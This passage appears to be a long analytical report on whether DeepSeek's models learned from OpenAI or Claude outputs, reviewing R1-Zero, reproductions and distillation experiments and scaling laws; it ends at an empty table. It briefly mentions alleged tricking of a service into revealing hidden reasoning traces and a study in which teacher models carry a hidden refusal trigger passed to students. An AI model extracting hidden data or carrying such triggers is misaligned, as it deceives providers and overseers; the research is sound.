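R1 scored only 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME. If DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero is true, text from another company's model could not have contributed much to R1's ability at competition mathematics, even if DeepSeek secretly used some in the later stages. Those stages improved R1's programming more, and its ability to follow instructions much more.

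The second row of the table is less favorable to DeepSeek. A few thousand traces were enough to raise V3's base model from about 16% to 59% on AIME. Some of that gain may come from learning to present answers properly, but most of it is probably reasoning. A similarly small number of good traces from o1 could presumably have had a similar effect, so the origin of the starting traces matters much more than their number. At 6,000 tokens each, 5,000 traces come to 30 million tokens, or 2% of the low estimate for DeepSeek's use of Claude.

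The 800,000 examples average 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion. Mathematics and programming make up 92% of that text, and DeepSeek says its own model wrote the reasoning. General examples make up 6%, and DeepSeek took some of them from V3's fine-tuning data, where Mansour and Heckel found signs of GPT-4o's answers. R1 may well have inherited some of GPT-4o's style from these examples, but they contributed little to its mathematical ability.

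### What DeepSeek told Nature's referees

OpenAI had already made its allegation when the paper went through peer review. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a Nature news report reprinted in Scientific American.

This denial covers the main accusation about R1, but it doesn't cover OpenAI's ordinary answers, the use of OpenAI's models as graders, or text from other companies.

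DeepSeek says it pre-trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. But it noticed that some pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", and it acknowledges that the model may have learned from them indirectly. It says it did not intentionally include text from OpenAI's models in the last phase of pre-training.

DeepSeek didn't say how much of V3's training data consisted of OpenAI's answers. If they made up 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens, they would total 14.8 billion tokens, 4 to 10 times the estimate for the Claude exchanges. DeepSeek could easily have gotten more of its rivals' text from the open web than from any secret campaign. But other companies train on the web too, so this text can't explain an advantage over them.

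Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told Nature that he couldn't be 100% sure DeepSeek had not trained R1 on OpenAI's examples, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that the recipe was probably good enough without them. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". That is fair, but a publication can give only limited evidence about what its authors left out of their data.

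The denial is easier to believe because ordinary customers could not copy o1's reasoning traces. OpenAI hid them when DeepSeek was building R1, as *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, a DeepLearning.AI article, noted. DeepSeek would have had to trick the service into revealing them, as Lambert recalls people accusing it of doing, or ask a model to reconstruct them, as Anthropic later reported happening with Claude. DeepSeek could have used o1's final answers as reference answers, but its own model would still have had to find the reasoning that led to them.

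R1-Zero's faults also fit DeepSeek's account. A model that had learned to reason from OpenAI's visible answers would probably have written more tidily and kept to one language. This evidence is only circumstantial, because long reinforcement learning could have worsened the style of a model first trained on good examples.

### Other groups' reproductions

Researchers outside DeepSeek have tried the R1-Zero recipe on smaller models. Liu and colleagues applied it, with their corrected version of GRPO, to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 43.3%. The training took 27 hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips, and the model had no solutions from a stronger model to imitate.

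*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied similar training to several base models, including one with 24 billion parameters from the French company Mistral. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested the Mistral model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and found that its score rose from 21.4% to 75.8% after the training.

These results are good evidence that a base model can improve a lot without a teacher during reinforcement learning. They probably overstate how much mathematics it learns, because a base model's score depends heavily on how the question is presented. On MATH-500, Liu and colleagues got 69.0% from Qwen2.5-Math-7B when they gave it only the question, 50.6% with Alibaba's prompt template and 0.0% with DeepSeek's. Training that started from DeepSeek's template could therefore raise the score by 69 points just by getting the model to answer as well as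 it already could when given only the question.

V3's base model, by contrast, rarely answered a question given without a template, but did so more often with DeepSeek's template. R1-Zero's starting score of 15.6% is therefore less likely to be misleadingly low.

Another difficulty is that many reproductions use Qwen models, which may have already learned from a teacher before reinforcement learning began. Liu and colleagues say that Alibaba included questions and answers from chat models in Qwen2.5-Math's pre-training, and they suspect that this is why Qwen2.5 models answer so readily without a template. Mistral's model is a useful comparison because it comes from a different company, although outsiders can't inspect its pre-training data either.

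The reproductions also fall well short of R1-Zero. The runs that Kou and colleagues studied used models of at most 32 billion parameters, while V3 has 671 billion. A larger base model solves more problems by chance, so it has more to learn from, which could explain the gap between 43.3% and R1-Zero's 77.9% on AIME. That explanation is still an extrapolation from smaller models, and a successful reproduction shows only that DeepSeek could have trained R1-Zero this way.

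### Self-checking before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek presented R1-Zero's habit of checking and correcting itself as emerging from reinforcement learning. To test this, Liu and colleagues ran V3's base model, which had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, on 500 mathematics questions. Its answers already included "Aha", "wait" and suggestions to verify the problem, and one included "Wait, I'm overthinking." The researchers also ran R1-Zero and found such passages more often, but answers that contained them weren't necessarily more accurate.

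Kou and colleagues then studied where models get the word "wait". They examined 18 cases of reinforcement learning on base models that rarely used it. The models' accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 cases they still used the word less than once in 20,000 tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models that learned from other models' reasoning traces started using it. Olmo 3 did so partway through training, when its developers added such traces to the data. Reinforcement learning then raised its use of the word from about 5 to nearly 13 times per 1,000 tokens.

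Kou and colleagues did not test V3's base model, but the two studies' findings are consistent. R1-Zero probably inherited its use of "wait" from V3's pre-training text, and reinforcement learning made it more frequent. That reopens the question of where V3 got this usage. DeepSeek wrote that V3 had been trained on "a significant volume of reasoning trace data" in mathematical and programming text from the web.

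OpenAI's models are an unlikely source for the self-correcting style. o1-preview appeared only in September 2024, and V3's pre-training, which took about 54 days, ended before V3's release that December. Most of the OpenAI text on the web at that time must have come from older models, which seldom corrected themselves at length. People do write "wait" when they work through a problem on a forum, and "awkward silence" looks more like a phrase from a chat or a story than from ChatGPT. AI text is still a possible source, since nobody outside DeepSeek can search V3's data.

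OpenAI's older models may also have helped V3 less visibly, through its pre-training text. GPT-4 writes clear, step-by-step solutions to ordinary problems. If the text included many of these, they could have raised the share of problems that V3 solved by luck, giving reinforcement learning more successes to work with. But the web also has plenty of human solutions, and DeepSeek has not published enough to calculate how much difference GPT-4's solutions made.

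The word "wait" is a poor measure of reasoning ability. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 traces full of the word, until the model wrote it 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word had disappeared and the model's accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. So V3's early self-checking weakens DeepSeek's claim that its model learned to reflect on its own, but it doesn't show that R1's mathematical ability came from another company's model.

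### V3.2 and V4

DeepSeek has since moved from training one model on everything to training specialist models. For V3.2, models specialized in different fields generated training examples for a general model, which then went through more reinforcement learning. For V4, DeepSeek kept the specialist models but replaced the general model's reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation.

Each V4 specialist starts as a copy of the same base model. DeepSeek fine-tunes one copy on mathematics, another on programming, and others on agentic work or following instructions. It then trains each copy with GRPO, using rewards suited to its field. Finally, DeepSeek uses the specialists as teachers for a single general model.

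The teachers in that last step are DeepSeek's own models, and ordinary paid access to a rival's model would not be enough to use it as a teacher instead. DeepSeek's reliance on distillation in this step is therefore not evidence that it copied anyone.

Outside text could have entered training earlier, when DeepSeek fine-tuned the specialists. In its overview, *DeepSeek-V4* describes the examples only as "high-quality, domain-specific data" and doesn't state who or what wrote them. If the programming specialist had learned from Claude's work, the general model would have indirectly learned some of it too. Examples of agentic work would be the most useful to take from a rival, because a model must take many correct actions in a row before a program can reward it, which a base model rarely does by chance.

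This gap coincides with the later accusations. The American agencies allege that DeepSeek targeted Claude models up to Sonnet 4.5, which came out months before V4. DeepSeek's denial to Nature's referees concerned R1 and OpenAI, so it doesn't answer that allegation. Many companies don't describe their data in detail, and DeepSeek may have seen no reason to, but V4's published recipe is compatible with heavy use of Claude or none.

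### What DeepSeek's papers can prove

DeepSeek has made a strong case that reinforcement learning with checkable answers produces large gains in mathematics without a stronger model to imitate, because others can repeat the method. Its papers can't establish that it used nothing else, since DeepSeek has not published its training data and the Nature referees could judge only what the company told them about it.

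Even the detailed R1 paper doesn't fully explain what data R1-Zero was trained on. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each, or 332,800 problems in total. DeepSeek described this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies a set of 208,000 problems, but it lists only about 88,000 reasoning problems. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a larger set for R1-Zero than for R1, but an outsider can't tell and so can't reconstruct the run from the paper alone.

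DeepSeek might not know the origin of all its data. It says it gets some datasets from other companies under signed agreements, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. A supplier could have used ChatGPT or Claude to write part of what it sold. DeepSeek could then truthfully say that it did not intentionally use such text.

Outsiders could test the central claim about R1-Zero more directly, because DeepSeek has released the weights of V3's base model. A laboratory with enough chips could collect its own competition problems, run GRPO on the same model and see whether the model gets close to 77.9% on AIME. The run would be affordable, since DeepSeek says the added training for R1 cost $294,000. If it succeeded, DeepSeek would have had little need for o1's traces to build R1, though the base model would still contain whatever it had learned from OpenAI's answers on the web.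 If it failed, DeepSeek might have had undisclosed help from a teacher model, or the laboratory might just have collected worse problems.

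## Experiments on what a student model gains from a teacher

Outsiders can't retrain DeepSeek's models without other companies' text, but researchers have run similar experiments on smaller models by training the same base model with and without a teacher.

### The models DeepSeek distilled from R1

The strongest evidence that distillation works comes from DeepSeek itself. After training R1, the company fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on 800,000 examples generated with R1. It did no reinforcement learning on these students. For comparison, it trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. The scores below are from the paper *DeepSeek-R1*. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming contest problems.

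| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | The teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 70B | Distilled from R1 | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B | Distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 14B | Distilled from R1 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 7B | Distilled from R1 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
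| Llama 8B | Distilled from R1 | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B | Reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The distilled 32B model came within about 7 points of R1 on AIME and 3 on MATH. On every test, it beat the model that had learned by trial and error, with a lead of more than 25 points on AIME.

Reinforcement learning works poorly on small models, which seldom solve a hard problem by luck. DeepSeek first tried it on a 7-billion-parameter dense model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves. DeepSeek saw large gains only with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. A teacher helps a small model by supplying solutions that it would almost never find itself. But the teacher must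 be trained first, and R1 needed a far larger base model and its own reinforcement learning.

The table also shows that the smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but lost nearly two thirds of it on AIME. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points to this decline and doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

### How few examples are enough

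A student can get much of this benefit from far fewer than 800,000 examples. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and had R1 answer each once. They kept every answer, including the roughly 15% that were wrong, and fine-tuned the 32B Qwen base model on them for five passes. They compared the fine-tuned model with three models that other groups had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning. HMMT is a harder school competition than AIME.

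| Model | Training problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distilled from R1 | 920 | 61.2 | 50.0 | 34.6 | 60.0 |
| DAPO (reinforcement learning) | 17,000 | 50.6 | 32.9 | 13.8 | 48.7 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (reinforcement learning) | 57,000 | 41.9 | 33.3 | 20.9 | 57.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (reinforcement learning) | 8,000 | 27.3 | 10.2 | 5.4 | 48.4 |
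| Base model | none | 16.8 | 8.3 | 1.9 | 34.9 |

The base model's score of 16.8 on AIME 2024 is also a baseline for DeepSeek's results. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples raised that score by about 56 points, and the other group's 920 examples raised it by 44, roughly four-fifths as much. The fraction is approximate because the two groups tested their models under different settings.

The student's GPQA score rose by 25 points even though it had trained only on mathematics problems, which can't have taught it much biology or chemistry. The base model must already have had more scientific knowledge than it could use, and training on R1's answers taught it to work through a question at length. The student's answers on AIME 2024 averaged about 14,000 tokens, compared with about 1,100 for the base model.

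Two earlier projects, s1 and LIMO, also reported large gains from about a thousand examples or fewer. Both used carefully selected examples and started from a version of Qwen2.5 that had probably already been through reinforcement learning, so it was less clear how much the examples had contributed. Hu and colleagues avoided both complications. A later study, *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026), again found that a model distilled on fewer than 920 examples could beat models trained by reinforcement learning.

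A student can also acquire what a teacher learned by reinforcement learning without repeating the process. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 62.6% on a mathematics test with a copy that reinforcement learning had raised to 74.8%. Fine-tuning the original on its own correct answers raised its score to only 63.4%, but fine-tuning it on the copy's correct answers, at most eight per question, raised it to 74.2%, nearly matching the copy.

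### Style and substance

These results would have surprised many researchers in 2023, when Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues published *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. For a while, the paper was the standard argument against distilling a rival's chatbot. The researchers fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Human raters judged the students' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. But on tests of abilities that the training examples didn't cover well, the students closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT. They picked up ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy. The researchers concluded that developers would gain more by improving their base models than by imitating ChatGPT.

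The amount of text doesn't explain why later students did better. Hu and colleagues' 920 answers, at 10,000 tokens each, total about 9 million tokens, well within the range of the 2023 study. The content was different, since ChatGPT's answers mostly presented conclusions, while R1's traces include the attempts, checks and corrections that led to them. Base models, which the 2023 study recommended improving, had also become much better by then, so they had more knowledge that training on traces could draw out. Competition mathematics also has answers that a program can check, so an impressive style alone can't raise the score.

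Some of what students learn from traces is still style. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that the tokens whose ranking changed most after fine-tuning on long traces were mainly words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". Hu and colleagues tested how much such words matter by preventing their student from writing "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and others. Its scores fell but remained comparable, and it found other ways to express doubt or change its approach, so it had learned something about solving problems as well as R1's vocabulary.

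### Skills and facts

The 2023 students were weak on factual accuracy. A recent experiment separates factual knowledge from reasoning skill more cleanly than any benchmark can. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) invented facts by filling 25 tables with random digits. Each table assigns an output digit to every pair of input digits. No rule connects the entries, so a model can only memorise them.

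The skill was combining lookups in the right order. In a chain, each step uses the result of the step before. In a tree, the model must work out separate branches, keep their results and join them later. For example, $((a \circ_1 b) \circ_2 c) \circ_3 d$ is a chain and $(a \circ_1 b) \circ_3 (c \circ_2 d)$ is a tree, where $\circ_1$ means a lookup in table 1. Both need the same number of lookups in the same tables.

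Tang and Yang taught a student 20 of the tables and how to follow chains. They then trained copies of it further to make teachers. One teacher learned the other five tables and another learned to solve trees. They then used on-policy distillation with the usual reverse divergence, in which the student writes answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for them. They repeated this with four models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters.

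On average, students of the tree teacher solved 79.1% of trees with shapes they had never seen, while students of a teacher with no extra training solved 0.7%. Students of the fact teacher got only 13.1% of single lookups in the new tables right, and 0.5% of chains of those lookups. In the examples that Tang and Yang inspected, the student followed the steps in the correct order but filled in wrong digits.

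The pattern was similar with real questions, though weaker for skills. After distillation from a teacher that answered 84.6% of 809 questions about recent events correctly, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 9.6%, slightly below its starting score of 11.3%. Distillation from a mathematics teacher that scored 43.8% raised the same student's score from 17.4% to 23.9%.

The cause is the loss function. A student trained with the reverse divergence can hardly learn a fact to which it gives almost no probability, because this loss weights everything by the student's own probabilities. Suppose a teacher gives the right token a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.001, with one wrong token taking the rest in each case. Training on the teacher's full distribution raises the student's logit for the right token by the difference between the two probabilities, 0.989. With the reverse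 divergence, the increase is only about 0.011, or about 86 times smaller.

When Tang and Yang switched to the ordinary direction, a Gemma student's score on new facts rose from 33.0% to 94.1%, and a Qwen student's from 11.0% to 54.1%. Both students scored about the same when the teacher wrote the text. This matters for the accusations against DeepSeek because output distillation, the form available to paying customers, also works in the ordinary direction, so bought text can teach facts as well as skills. However, the buyer has to ask about each fact, and the web is a cheaper source for most facts. DeepSeek used on-policy distillation to merge its own specialists into V4, so the experiment is more relevant to what V4 could learn from them than to what it could learn from Claude.

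### Small students and long traces

A trace can be too difficult for the student. Li and colleagues fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models on long or short solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. The long solutions came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, and the short ones came from an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Student | After long traces | After short solutions | Difference |
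| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 |

All five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer, including two Llama models, did worse when trained on long traces than on short solutions. The smallest also learned more from a 3-billion-parameter teacher than from one with 72 billion. Training the 3B Qwen student on one part long traces and four parts short solutions raised its score to 45.9, higher than with either kind alone.

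DeepSeek's 1.5B student learned from R1's long traces and still scored 28.9 on AIME, which seems to contradict this. But it had more than a hundred times as many examples, and its base model specialised in mathematics. Li and colleagues found that long traces did less harm to a 1.5B model with that specialisation, and they suspect that small students struggle partly because they know too little about the subject. This problem matters little for DeepSeek, whose models are far above the size at which long traces start to help.

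### Losses that test scores hide

A student that matches its teacher on the main benchmark may still be less reliable. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) collects evidence of this from earlier studies. A student may keep its accuracy but become worse at judging when it is likely to be wrong, recovering from its own mistakes, citing the right evidence or handling unusual inputs. In one set of tests on code models, students that had kept their accuracy had performance drops under adversarial attack up to 285% greater than their teachers'. The paper argues for better reporting and presents no new experiment. It doesn't estimate how often these losses occur or how large they usually are.

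Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, tried to correct two such problems, untruthful answers and poor ethical judgement, after distillation. In students from the GPT-2 family, their method improved a measure of ethical judgement by 5% to 9% and one of truthfulness by 2% to 5%. The students' ability to predict text got at most 1.6% worse, which suggests a developer can fix some of these faults with little loss of that ability. The study doesn't show how much distillation contributed to the faults, and its largest student had only 1.2 billion parameters.

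Ordinary text also leaves out behaviour that a teacher rarely displays. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a hidden trigger. They then trained students on general prompts that included no examples of this behaviour. Students that learned from the teachers' text refused at most 3% of triggered requests, while students that matched the teachers' full next-token probabilities refused 19% to 85.5%.

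In another part of that study, distillation raised a test score without a matching gain in ability. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma teacher on GPQA questions, then had it answer unrelated general prompts. A student trained only on those answers went from 29.3% to 35.9% on GPQA Diamond, about 13 more correct answers out of 198. A smaller Qwen student also improved with a GPQA-trained teacher, but not with one that hadn't seen the questions. The students and teachers came from the same model families, and earlier research suggests that this kind of transfer through unrelated text requires a shared base model. DeepSeek's models don't share one with GPT or Claude, so this effect is unlikely to explain DeepSeek's scores. Training on a rival's answers to questions that closely resemble a benchmark's could still inflate them.

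A student model's gaps in knowledge are easier to notice. Epoch AI says OpenAI's "mini" models, which it describes as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that require recalling facts. Yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Similarly, DeepSeek's 70B Llama student did slightly worse than its 32B Qwen student on AIME but three points better on GPQA, perhaps because a larger network can store more scientific knowledge.

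### New ability or easier access to old ability

Researchers disagree about whether training of this kind gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often. To find out, they let a model try each problem many times. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The model can solve the problem, even though it would almost always fail an ordinary test that allows one attempt.

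Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models were well ahead of their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test with 128 attempts per problem, the 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version.

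Lucky guesses could produce this result, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems. The base model had solved 25 problems in a set of school problems that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them it had written at least one valid line of reasoning. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as currently practised, mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce.

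DeepSeek's distilled 7B student solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues inferred that it had learned new ways of reasoning from R1. But they compared only one distilled model in this way, and it had been trained on 800,000 examples.

Kim and colleagues proposed that the new element a student gains from its teacher is knowledge. They trained a 1.5B student on a teacher's solutions, but only to problems the student could already solve at least once in 256 attempts. This student became more accurate on a single attempt, but its base model caught up when both were given many attempts. By contrast, DeepSeek's 1.5B student solved 70.0% of AIME 2025 within 256 attempts. The base model solved 56.7% and didn't improve even with 512 attempts.

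The percentages make that evidence look stronger than it is. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the difference is between solving 21 and solving 17. DeepSeek's student also had a stronger teacher and at least 27 times as many examples, since Kim and colleagues used at most four answers to each of 7,500 problems. More practice on a wider range of problems might explain the difference, even if the student gained no new knowledge.

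Reinforcement learning may be less limited than Yue and colleagues found. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites studies in which longer, carefully controlled training extended the range of problems a model could solve. Standard training may give too little weight to rare correct answers. Kim and colleagues described how GRPO can even make them rarer. When every attempt at a hard problem fails, the model learns only from easier problems, which can lower its chance of solving the hard one.

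On-policy distillation doesn't guarantee that a student gains new abilities. In *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), students in some settings kept or widened their lead over the models they had started from as the number of attempts grew, but in other settings they fell behind those models.

The distinction matters more for working out where R1's ability came from than for using the model, since a user usually wants the right answer on the first attempt and may have no way to pick it out of 256 attempts. If Yue and colleagues' conclusion holds for a model as large as V3, most of R1's ability was already present after pre-training, and reinforcement learning made it reliable. The origin of V3's pre-training text, including the OpenAI answers that DeepSeek found on the web, would then deserve more attention than the origin of R1's fine-tuning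 examples.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

A student that only imitates usually performs at or below its teacher's level. Kim and colleagues' best student scored 0.6 points below its teacher, and none of DeepSeek's students matched R1 on the tests in the table above.

A developer can improve on the teacher by training the student only on the teacher's correct answers. R1 solves 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt, but solves 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. A developer who can check the answers could therefore collect correct solutions to problems that R1 usually gets wrong. R1's second round of fine-tuning was similar, since most of its data consisted of correct answers from an earlier version. It raised the AIME score by only about 4 points and the LiveCodeBench score by one, and lowered the MATH score by half a point, so selection alone seems to have a modest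 effect.

The student can also start out stronger than the teacher. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 32B Qwen model on solutions written by a 3B model, and it averaged 53.0 on their five tests, compared with 39.4 for the 3B model after training on its own solutions. The larger model evidently kept much of its own ability while learning from the weaker one. A company with a strong base model could likewise use a rival's model to teach it the few skills in which the rival is ahead.

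The most promising way for a student to surpass its teacher is reinforcement learning after distillation. Once the teacher's examples have taught the student to solve hard problems fairly often, it can learn from its own successes. DeepSeek wrote that this step could substantially improve its distilled models, but left it to other researchers. *RLKD* (2025) tried a related method. It took a student that had already learned from reasoning traces and rewarded it for matching the structure of its teacher's reasoning. The student improved further, especially when it had several attempts at each question.

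### How well the results apply to DeepSeek

Most of these students had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, while V3 has 671 billion and V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. Distillation beat reinforcement learning on a 32B model but lost to it on V3's base model. The 32B Qwen model scored 61.2 on AIME after fine-tuning on 920 of R1's answers, compared with at most 50.6 from reinforcement learning alone. V3's base model scored 59.0 after fine-tuning on a few thousand traces and 77.9 after reinforcement learning alone. Qwen's traces were better, since they came from R1 and V3's came from the weaker R1-Zero. Still, the main reason to prefer a teacher for a 32B model is that it finds too few solutions by itself, and that problem had largely disappeared at V3's size.

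These experiments also used open models with visible reasoning traces, R1 and QwQ, as teachers, whereas OpenAI hid o1's traces. Li and colleagues' results show roughly how much a student loses by learning only from ordinary solutions. Their 32B Qwen student averaged 73.0 after training on long traces and 59.3 after training on short solutions, but the difference was less than 4 points for their 70B Llama student. Those figures may partly reflect a difference in quality between the two teachers. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts had Claude reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers. Training on such reconstructions might recover some of the loss, but none of these experiments tested reconstructed traces from a closed model.

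The small-data results weaken one argument in DeepSeek's favour, Lambert's view that 150,000 exchanges with Claude were probably too few to matter for V4. Hu and colleagues greatly improved a 32B model with less than 1% of that number. But their student did not already produce long reasoning, while DeepSeek had been training reasoning models since R1. Claude's mathematical reasoning would therefore probably have added little to V4, though its agentic work could have added more.

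The experiments are least informative about agents that work for hours with tools. They mostly test mathematics, with some science and programming, and none trained a student on records of such work. Epoch AI expects that a laboratory with less computing power would still have to build practice environments and do reinforcement learning itself, even if a stronger model's examples gave it a better start.

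## Estimates of how much computing distillation saves

These experiments measured how much a teacher raises a student's test scores. DeepSeek is famous for how little computing it needed, so it also helps to estimate how much more training a developer would need to reach the same level without a teacher. Researchers have measured this for small models, but there are only rough comparisons for models as large as DeepSeek's.

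### A formula for the student's loss

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran what they believed was the largest controlled study of distillation at the time. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They used logit distillation, so each student learned from the teacher's full probability distribution at every token. They used the results to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources that went into it.

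For ordinary training, their law is

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are fitted constants. For a distilled student, the law becomes

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

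The student's loss, $L_S$, is the teacher's loss, $L_T$, plus a term that measures how badly the student mimics the teacher. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets more parameters, $N_S$, or more tokens, $D_S$. The middle part compares $L_T$ with $\tilde{L}_S$, the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens.

The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, $L_T$. A small teacher trained for a long time is as useful as a large one trained briefly if both predict text equally well. But a better teacher is harder to mimic, so the rest of the formula grows as $L_T$ falls. Past a certain point, improving the teacher makes the student worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a similar result by Lu and Liu, in which weak teachers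 improved larger students while the gains from stronger teachers levelled off or reversed.

### When ordinary training catches up

A teacher model's probabilities help most when the student model has little text to learn from. With enough ordinary text, the student can learn them without the teacher, and imitating the teacher's mistakes can limit the student's performance.

Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training always matches distillation eventually, given enough tokens or computing, even when the teacher's computing isn't counted. Larger students need more computing to reach that point. V3 trained on 29 times as many tokens as any model in the study and has three times as many active parameters as the study's largest model. These differences have opposite effects, so the study's formula doesn't show whether a teacher would still have helped at V3's scale.

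### Why a free teacher changes the sum

The result also depends on who pays for the teacher. In simplified form, the total computing is

$$\text{FLOP} \approx \underbrace{6N_S D_S}_{\text{training the student}} + \underbrace{2N_T D_S}_{\text{running the teacher}} + \underbrace{6N_T D_T}_{\text{training the teacher}}.$$

Take an invented student with 10 billion parameters and a teacher with 50 billion, each trained on a trillion tokens.

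| What the developer pays for | Total FLOP | Multiple of the student's own training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training the student | 0.6 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Training the student and running the teacher | 1.6 × 10²³ | 2.7 |
| Training both models, with the teacher's running costs spread over many students | 3.6 × 10²³ | 6 |
| Everything | 4.6 × 10²³ | 7.7 |

A developer who has to pay for the teacher as well could instead train the student on 7.7 trillion tokens without distillation. Busbridge and colleagues found that this is always the better choice for a developer who has no teacher yet and wants only one student. Distillation saves computing only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses.

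The first row applies to a company that learns from a rival's model, if only the company's own chips are counted. An American company that distils its flagship model into a cheaper one is in a similar position, because it needed the flagship anyway.

The formula overstates what DeepSeek could have gained from paid access, because customers don't get full probabilities and the students in the study had a teacher's guidance on every token. The text Anthropic recorded would cover only a tiny fraction of a pre-training run.

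### A scaling law for text

In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to what a customer can do. They had a small language model rewrite web pages as mathematical expositions, tables, tutorials or lists of questions and answers, then trained new models on mixtures of original and rewritten pages. Their largest runs used 10²² FLOP, about a tenth of the compute used to train the rewriter. The scores below are in bits per byte, a form of loss, so lower is better.

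| Model | Training FLOP | Average over 16 text collections | Collections on which it beat the rewriter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
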